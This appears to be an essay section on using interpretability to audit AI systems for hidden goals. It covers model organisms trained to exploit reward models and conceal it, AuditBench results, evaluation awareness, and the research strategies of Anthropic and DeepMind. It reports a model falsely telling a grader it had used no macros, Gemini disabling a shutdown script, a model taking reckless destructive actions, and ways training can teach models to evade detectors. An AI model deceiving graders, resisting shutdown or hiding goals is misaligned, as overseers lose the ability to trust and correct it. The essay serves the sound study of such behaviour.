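John Wentworth proposed the most ambitious version in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). His strategy, "Just Retarget the Search", would use interpretability to replace a system's goal as well as read it. Researchers would find the system's own concept of something they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. They would also find the process it uses to search for ways to reach a goal, and point that process at the concept. Similarly, a driver can enter a new destination in a satnav without knowing how it plans a route.

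Wentworth assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the system has a suitable concept, and that the system contains a general-purpose search that takes its goal as an input. He does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because people would still have to choose the target and a slightly wrong choice could be fatal.

In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic doubted that a capable system would rely mainly on search, because a system that can perform 10^15 calculations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It has to use rules of thumb to come up with a few plans worth comparing, and those rules may be specific to its goal. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging who is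 winning would no longer help.

Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is. He also pointed out that people can switch goals easily. For example, one person's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and making April Fools' jokes. But he conceded that people mostly act out of habit and seldom use this ability.

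There is little evidence so far that networks store goals in this way. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find and change the goals of a small agent trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers could partly redirect the agent's reflexes, but it had no long-term planning that they could redirect toward a new goal. The chess network Leela does look ahead, but its learned preferences can override what it finds.

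Detecting a goal is easier than replacing one. Wentworth's critic noted that even weak interpretability tools might reveal that a system is thinking about making pathogens, but that retargeting the system requires very good tools. Researchers have therefore mostly tested detection.

### A model that exploits its graders

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find the flaw. Such a model is called a model organism. The best-known one comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic.

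The model's hidden objective concerns reward models. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a separate network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its objective. It was first trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

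The other five preferences test whether the model learned a goal or just 47 separate habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in a similar way. It also came to exploit the preferences they had left out of that later training. A model that had learned only separate habits would not be expected to do this.

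According to the invented study, reward models also give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training may have affected a chatbot's behaviour, so the model's objective included hiding that objective. Before the replication's final stage of training, an interrogator asked the model why it gave probabilities both as percentages and as odds. It attributed this to reward models and cited the Oxford study. After that stage, it called the odds "a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful", and it almost never admitted to the objective, even to an interrogator who already knew about it.

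Some indirect tricks still worked on the original model. When Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the reward-model biases. When they had it complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Both tricks failed almost completely on the replication.

Four teams of people investigated the original model. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier audits of this model depended crucially on access to its training data. Even the interpretability work in the original game used a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the invented documents. This seriously limits the reply, because an auditor who can search the training data may find the goal described there, but a real system could acquire a harmful goal that no document describes.

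### Auditing the same model with AI agents

A person can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start fresh each time, so researchers can run it repeatedly and measure how much each tool helps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Many attempts failed because the agent stuck to an early hypothesis. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel attempts, the success rate rose to 42%.

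Five independent attempts with a 13% success rate would include at least one correct answer about half the time. The 42% rate from many attempts therefore suggests that part of the difficulty was recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. Anthropic also cautions that it developed the agent on this same game, so the agent may do worse elsewhere.

The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that a dictionary of features might therefore be little more than a complicated way of searching the training data. They repeated the audit with a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English, and trained both only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game.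 To succeed, it had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models.

Agents with the NLA could do this without access to the training data. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the NLA's descriptions of the activations behind the answer. Some descriptions identified the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases, and some mentioned the Oxford study. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

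The NLA's verbalizer, the part that writes the descriptions, starts as a copy of the model under investigation, which was trained on the invented documents. It might therefore read only "needless chocolate" from an activation and supply the Oxford study from its own memory. An auditor would then learn that the model knew about the study, but not that this knowledge was influencing the recipe. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which is some evidence that the activations did matter. An auditor who chose that layer would have missed the main finding.

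The simplest method, searching the training data, worked very well when it was available. Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training often found the invented study almost immediately by typing in "reward model". They did better than agents with access to all the training data, which mostly looked in the later stages.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One model organism cannot show whether a method works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of the Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. It also trained the models not to confess.

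An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it could submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only talks to the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | A second AI writes many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
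| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message in many different conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The second AI writes the first words of many answers, and the model continues them | 51.6% |
| The same three without a helper | The agent has to think of the texts itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | The agent compares normal answers with steered ones | 22.3% |

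The three best tools don't look inside the model. One of the models praised the work of Anthropic's researchers extravagantly but treated everyone else normally, so an agent that never mentioned Anthropic could not notice anything odd. When the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote some as Anthropic employees, and the agent then tried those messages.

Interpretability tools occasionally made a large difference. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in their summary that, in one group of models, agents never discovered the opposition to AI regulation through conversation alone but did so in 88% of attempts with an activation oracle. But over the whole benchmark, these tools were less useful than the best conversation-based methods. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test NLAs.

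Agents also sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool provided. They often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. They followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as unimportant. Better agents might therefore get more out of the same tools.

These results weaken the completeness assumption, since auditors found more than half of the hidden behaviours while reading little or nothing of the models' internal states. But a 58% success rate is far from reliable, especially with ten guesses. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often auditors would report one in a model that has none.

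A smaller test did include harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the task easier.

### When a model recognises a test

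Auditors who rely on behaviour can also be misled when a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail experiment. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and the model may not mention it. Whether a model thinks it is being tested is another narrow question that an auditor could try to answer without understanding everything else about the model.

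Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of its behaviour and nine of its abilities. For each transcript, they generated descriptions of the activations at 50 randomly chosen points in the model's response. If any description showed that the model recognised a test, they counted the whole transcript as a case of evaluation awareness.

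The share of aware transcripts was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. In one transcript from a similar blackmail test, the model chose not to blackmail anyone. Its reasoning did not mention suspicion, but one of the NLA's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The 5% threshold is low. One flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake, which makes the comparison with real use important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, and in both the user was designing an evaluation.

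The researchers could not check the NLA's readings against what the model really believed, so they tested whether the readings changed when they should. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the readings, and steering it away lowered them. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. For example, they turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The readings stayed the same or fell on all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

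The readings are useful for comparing tests, but they are not estimates of how strongly the model suspects it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, partly because 50 points are a small sample of a long response.

Auditors may not need a complex tool to find a hidden goal. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in an earlier Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more elaborate methods.

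The NLA also found an attempt at deception that nobody had planted. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not explain why, but the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model expected a grader to read the program and meant the line to mislead the grader. An auditor could understand this deception without being able to write the program.

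### Goals that nobody has described

All the hidden goals in these audits were ideas people had already thought of. A superhuman system might pursue something people have no concept for, and an NLA could only describe it in the nearest familiar words. The vault's owner would have this problem if the AI were protecting some property of the atoms that usually goes along with a safe diamond.

But auditors might not need to identify the final goal. In his introduction to the list that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky argues for expecting danger because systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and to hide their intentions until they were sure of winning. If he is right, even a system with an incomprehensible goal would have to think about money, computers and what its overseers suspect. Auditors could look for these thoughts because people understand all three subjects.

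Looking for a hidden goal would not help with a system that caused harm without hiding anything. Such a system could work towards a slightly wrong goal with no plan to deceive anyone, and the harm might lie in technical details that its overseers couldn't follow.

A goal might also be spread through a network instead of stored in one place. AuditBench provides some evidence on this, because it trained half of its models on documents describing their hidden behaviour and the other half on example conversations demonstrating it.

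The models that had read descriptions were much easier to audit than those that had learned from examples. Among models with the weaker training against confession, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had read descriptions, but the rate stayed at about 34% for those that had learned from examples. The best tool, text completion with a helper, was also far more useful on models that had read descriptions, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time.

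One likely explanation is that a model that has read about its own behaviour already has a concept of it, which a tool can detect or the model can reveal by accident. The model that exploited reward models had also read a detailed account of what it was doing. A real system would be more likely to acquire a bad goal through rewards for its actions, without reading a description of it. If so, the models that learned from examples are a better guide to real systems, and they give less reason for optimism.

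A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* counters that companies put much more effort into making their products seem friendly than researchers put into a model organism. A real system's outputs may therefore reveal less than a test model's, which would make the real system's internal states more valuable by comparison.

### What a clean audit is worth

Nanda's main argument in that 2025 post is about audits that find nothing. He used to believe that interpretability was the most realistic way to make sure a powerful system was not deceiving people, because a system can easily say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its own thoughts would be much harder. He now thinks that people who argue this way hold behavioural tests to a strict standard that they forget to apply to interpretability.

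Interpretability tools miss some features, and researchers misread some of the features the tools do find. Nanda describes models as having a clean part that researchers can interpret and a long tail of messy, half-learned rules of thumb. He guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the clean part, but he isn't sure. An auditor may be able to find evidence of deception, but proving that there is none is much harder, because the auditor may have missed it.

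A clean audit result is stronger evidence when the audit is more likely to detect a hidden goal. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and their audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5%. If it finds 99%, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But nobody can measure the detection rate for superhuman systems in advance, since rates from model organisms may not carry over.

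One commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out the rest and anything hidden in it. Another replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda added that many parts that each made sense could still combine in unexpected ways, and that a superintelligence might be able to hide something in a system people thought they understood.

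Nanda still sees a use for interpretability. Its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests, so using both could catch more hidden goals. If one method misses 40% of them, the other misses 50%, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 20%. But without a major breakthrough, he expects neither method to make oversight of a superintelligence highly reliable, for which he suggests a rough standard of a 99.9% chance of preventing catastrophe. He is much less certain about what could happen if large numbers of AI systems did the research.

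The reply is therefore weaker than the audits alone might suggest. Partial reading can expose a hidden goal, so interpretability can help without being complete. But it is harder to declare a system safe this way, because the unread part might contain the goal, and the completeness assumption is closer to the truth for that purpose.

### Training against the detector

Developers who have a detector for bad intentions may be tempted to train the model until the detector finds none. Yudkowsky warns against this in point 27 of his list. The training rewards a model equally for having fewer bad intentions and for having bad intentions that the detector misses, so the detector becomes less trustworthy the more developers train against it.

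Developers can avoid much of this pressure by using a detector only to check a model. If it finds something, they could discard the model and start again. Suppose one training run in five produces a hidden goal and the detector catches 80% of these. About one in 20 of the models that pass would still have a hidden goal, however many times the developers started again. This holds only if the detector's earlier reports do not influence each new attempt. If developers keep adjusting training in response to them, they may gradually favour goals that the detector cannot find, even though they never train on its output directly.

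Yudkowsky also argues in point 26 that detecting one system's plan to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a stronger system without such a plan. Wentworth's retargeting would solve this problem if it worked, but it needs far better tools than detection does.

A more modest possibility is to find out where the bad behaviour came from. When NLA descriptions showed that Claude Opus 4.6 mistook English speakers for Russians, researchers traced the mistake to badly translated training examples, a kind of fault developers can correct. A goal that a system learned because it led to high rewards would be harder to remove, because developers would have to work out which rewards had produced it and change what they reward.

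## Limiting the aim: Anthropic's 2027 target and Google DeepMind's change of course

Audit methods take years to develop, but companies replace their best models within months. A method that reliably finds hidden goals may therefore arrive too late for the systems that most need it, and according to the lag claim it always will. In response to this shortage of time, Anthropic set a deadline for its interpretability research and tried to move faster, while Google DeepMind's team chose a smaller aim. By December 2026 the two programmes looked much alike.

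### Amodei's race

Anthropic's 2027 target comes from Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), which describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He hoped developers would one day scan a model before release, as a doctor gives a patient an MRI. The scan would have a high chance of finding a tendency to lie or seek power, or a flaw that lets users bypass its safeguards. Developers would treat the problem and scan again.

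Amodei would bet on such a scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but he thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist years earlier, as soon as 2026 or 2027. Only a more modest goal had a chance of being met by then. Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

He was hopeful because the field had moved so quickly. A year earlier, he wrote, nobody could trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. Anthropic had since found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, although he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. The 30 million figure includes many dead entries in the dictionary of features.

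To improve the odds, Amodei asked for more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. The export limits might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and those countries could use part of that time to get interpretability ready. He also wrote that every advance in interpretability helps, so he rejects both the completeness assumption and the claim that interpretability will always lag. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* likewise predicts that the tools can be ready before companies widely deploy superintelligent models, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

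### What interpretability has added to system cards

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and behavior in tests. Interpretability has contributed more to these assessments since Amodei wrote.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, at first showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising them. According to Nanda, the researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt that mentioned a test with those on a prompt that mentioned a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction might have made the model behave worse for an unrelated reason, but Nanda's team doubts it.

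Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contributed the natural language autoencoder that revealed Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that its internal states indicated awareness that it was crossing a line. Digital Applied (2026), a trade website and so a weaker source, reports another finding from the same card. In coding exercises where the model had good opportunities to exploit its grader, it showed awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes but almost never said so. This awareness affected how the model presented its work (for example, it added hedges) but not the code.

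Anyone who read only the models' outputs would have missed most of this. But the 2027 goal is to "reliably" detect "most" problems, and nobody has a full list of a real model's problems to measure that against. Even on AuditBench, where researchers had planted the problems themselves, the most successful tool often failed, and it did not read activations. Anthropic has promised less in its formal commitments than Amodei did in his essay. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as it stood in May 2026, Anthropic committed to including interpretability findings in its alignment assessments by 1 October and to checking its methods on deliberately misaligned models, both of which it could do while still missing most problems.

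Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on 3 December 2026, that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of the demand for this work comes from real incidents, such as cyberattacks by AI agents, after which people want to know what the model was thinking.

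Another reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In July 2025, Nanda told Wiblin that being able to read a model's reasoning in English was "so convenient, yet it is also very fragile". This decline is some of the best evidence for the lag claim. Reading the written reasoning took little effort and worked on each new model without adaptation, but progress in the models has made it less useful. Researchers now need interpretability tools to recover more of what the text used to reveal.

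With weeks to go before 2027, Anthropic has not shown that it can reliably detect most problems in its models. But it has shown that interpretability can find problems in its newest models, before their release, that other tests miss, which contradicts a strict version of the lag claim.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda had already told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. He did not expect anyone to overcome the technical and practical barriers to it before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level systems. He therefore accepts the lag claim for full understanding but not for partial understanding, which he expects to be useful as one safeguard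 among several.

The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It kept improving how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but nobody could say what a given level of accuracy was good for. The researchers learned more by trying the autoencoders on specific tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations the researchers had not thought of, but simple probes and steering worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

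Nanda and Wiblin discussed an example of a convincing result that can mislead. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to reach the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced one stored fact with another. But if someone told the model "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it also said Rome. The edit had probably drowned out the old fact without removing it. This difference matters when trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

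The team now measures its work with proxy tasks, which can be tested on today's models and stand in for what researchers will need to do on later ones. One example is making Sonnet 4.5 stop believing it was in a test, because future auditors will need to do the same with more capable models. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task their discovery helps with.

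They also try the simplest method first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and found that it was trying to finish a set of maths problems it had been given. Once the prompt stated that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that responds only when a model thinks "I should lie now" might score perfectly in tests and miss a model that lies more carefully. To imitate the oversight of a superhuman system, the team also suggests barring researchers from reading a model's outputs and letting them only show those outputs to a weaker model. This reproduces a gap in ability but little gap in concepts, because both models learned from human text.

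The programme's best answer to the lag claim is that simple methods are quick to repeat on each new model. Shone and Dunlap went further and tried single neurons, which need no extra training or labels. The neurons steered models about as well as trained tools did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Somebody still has to work out what each neuron does, but a Claude agent could do much of the selection.

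### Defending the larger aim

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for continuing to pursue full understanding. Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small, possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger shows the programmer many mistaken assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail, which will matter if future systems are built very differently from current ones.

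Gao thinks researchers can measure the field's progress without proxy tasks by replacing part of a network with their explanation of it and checking how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and gradually tighten them. Gao cites progress since 2022, when the circuit for one simple behaviour involved over 1,500 channels, spread across more than two dozen attention heads. OpenAI's sparse models handle behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though those models were designed to be readable. He hopes to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1 and to learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

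A commenter under Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, since no person can hold all of a model's detail in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Some components also take over when others fail, which makes it harder to establish what each one does. The commenter asked how this work would differ from pragmatic interpretability if researchers settled for well-supported answers instead of certain ones.

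Another commenter replied that ambitious interpretability could eventually achieve more than pragmatic methods. Pragmatic methods tend to produce a warning signal, and developers will be tempted to train models until the signal disappears, whereas deeper understanding might let them correct the underlying problem. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* similarly argues that ambitious work could in principle guarantee that a system reports its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic work seems only to strengthen existing safety strategies.

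*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the pragmatic programme judges interpretability by the same results as behavioural testing, even though interpretability takes more work. Research then survives only if it beats the simpler method, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. One critic of Google DeepMind's announcement added that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should keep doing work whose uses can't be predicted, but thinks too many already prefer it.

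The lag claim is a bigger problem for Gao's programme than for Google DeepMind's. GPT-1 dates from 2018, and current models are far more advanced. An interpretable GPT-1 would help with them only if the same patterns recur in them, or if AI could do much of the remaining work. The commenter who defended Gao's aim judged a research agenda by whether it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour, but Nanda's team doesn't expect to have that long.

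### Forecasting the weather without the molecules

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that reverse-engineering was the wrong aim from the start. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the air, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. A large model's weights fill terabytes, but an explanation a person can hold in mind may have to fit into a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. They suggest that if such a short description were possible, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

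They also list methods that disappointed. One popular technique highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, but the highlighting barely changed when researchers filled some of the network's layers with random numbers. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components in Chinchilla behind a single task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

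Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. The lag claim may apply less to such methods, because finding one direction for honesty need not take much more work in a large model than in a small one, whereas a full map grows with the model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* is more favorable to detailed study. It points out that people built neural networks themselves, and that biologists still study systems that should be harder to understand.

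The weather comparison limits what the argument about size can prove, because a forecast is useful even though nobody could rebuild the atmosphere from it, and a short explanation of a model might be useful too. Hendrycks and Hiscott's best objection to short explanations is that compression loses the unusual cases, where the danger often lies. This objection also applies to their own method. A single direction for honesty is a very compressed description, and a model could be dishonest in some rare situation that the direction does not cover. For example, probes trained on other kinds of falsehood missed sycophantic lies.

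### Letting readable systems help with their successors

A different way to limit the aim is to read only systems of roughly human ability, where Olah's curve places the clearest concepts, and have those systems help people with stronger ones. Olah has himself written that interpretability "may need to rely on AI automation", as *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) quotes him. The strategy has five steps:

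1. Developers build a system that is about as good at AI research as a human expert, and stop there for a while. They must be able to recognise that point, and their competitors must not force them past it.
2. Auditors check that the system is not deceiving them. Their tools have to be good enough for a system of this level.
3. The developers set many copies of the system to work on interpretability. They must be willing to spend computing power on this that could have gone into a successor, and people must be able to tell good research from bad.
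4. With the new tools, people and AI systems audit a slightly stronger model. The tools must carry over from one model to the next.
5. The stronger model takes over the research, and the cycle starts again. Errors must not build up along the way, which is the trust problem with AI explainers.

If all this works, nobody has to interpret a system far beyond their own level without help, so the comprehension claim matters much less. But the audit of the original system has to justify trusting it, and a partial reading is better at exposing a hidden goal than at ruling one out. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes Evan Hubinger on a further difficulty. A system that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle. Auditors could read every thought such a system had ever had and find nothing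 wrong, yet it might still seize power once it had the chance.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training specialised assistants that are superhuman at interpretability, instead of superhuman general systems. Developers would then not have to wait for a general system to reach a particular level of ability. An assistant's skill might not stay so narrow, however, because explaining how a model found a new proof may require a lot of mathematics.

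### "Human-level" in 2026

The strategy also assumes that "human-level" is a recognisable stage. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 was still "well below" the company's own researchers and engineers at AI research and development. Two months later, Alpöge released the Riemann proof and said Claude had ended up far ahead of him on it. Systems can evidently surpass people in one field before they match them in another. By the time a system can replace an interpretability researcher, it will probably have been superhuman in several other fields for some time, and people may already need help to understand what it does there.

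Even within AI research, it is hard to tell when models reach human level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Developers who planned to pause at human level might notice only afterwards that they had passed it. Anthropic's roadmap allows for AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

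AI is already speeding up the work that makes models more capable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The most worrying conclusion, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

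Nobody has published a comparable estimate for interpretability, but there is some indirect evidence:

- Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. If he is right, interpretability researchers who use the same agents may have gained as well.
- Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in 2026 that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on a neighbouring safety problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.
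- EleutherAI's estimate for explaining a model's features implies a roughly 150-fold fall in cost. Some of that came from better procedures and cheaper models, and it says nothing about whether the explanations were good enough.
- Within months of the paper on the Jacobian lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented an improved version that leaves out much of the noisy data and reveals hidden reasoning steps more reliably. They did not report how much AI had helped.

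Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and interpretability has few of those, so it may gain less from AI agents than capability research does. Proxy tasks would help by letting a research team score its methods automatically, so that agents could try thousands of variations and keep the best. But the agents could also learn to exploit a flawed score, so people would have to keep checking that high-scoring methods still helped explain how models work.

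### An illustration with invented growth rates

A small calculation shows why the size of this gain matters so much. The numbers are invented. Suppose that overseers need to read a certain amount of material in the most capable model, and that their tools can read a fiftieth of it. (A fiftieth is the hopeful end of Yudkowsky and Soares's guess about how far the field has come.) Each year the material grows by a factor *m* and the tools' reach by a factor *r*. If *r* is larger than *m*, the tools catch up after

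ln 50 / ln(*r*/*m*) years.

Suppose that without AI assistance, the material to interpret doubles every year and the reach of the tools triples. Doubling the pace of growth fits two years of progress into one, so a yearly factor of 2 becomes 4 and a factor of 3 becomes 9.

| Effect of AI assistance | Yearly growth of tools | Yearly growth of material | Tools catch up after | Growth of material by then |
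|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 2× | 9.6 years | 800× |
| Doubles the pace of models only | 3× | 4× | Never | – |
| Doubles both paces | 9× | 4× | 4.8 years | 800× |
| Doubles the pace of models, triples that of tools | 27× | 4× | 2.0 years | 17× |

If AI doubles the pace of both interpretability research and model development, the tools catch up in half the time, but by then the models have advanced as far as they would have at the original pace. So if models become dangerous at a certain level of ability rather than on a certain date, AI has to speed up interpretability more than model development to help.

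If overseers narrow their aim to detecting deception, and so need only a tenth of the material, tools without AI assistance catch up after 4 years, when the material has grown 16-fold, instead of after 9.6 years. But if models are improving faster than tools, a narrow aim only delays the shortfall. For example, if the tools' reach tripled each year while the material quadrupled, tools that could read twice as much as overseers need today would fall short in about two and a half years.

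The calculation assumes that the two rates are independent, but they may not be. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* warns that understanding models better could help developers make them more capable. In that case, improving the tools would also raise the pace they have to match.

Slowing the growth of models would help more than equal acceleration. If developers stopped making models larger for two years while the tools kept tripling their reach, the tools would catch up about four years after the pause ended, when the material had grown 19-fold instead of 800-fold. This is roughly how Amodei hoped to use a lead over China, but he thought any slowdown would be essentially impossible if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time.
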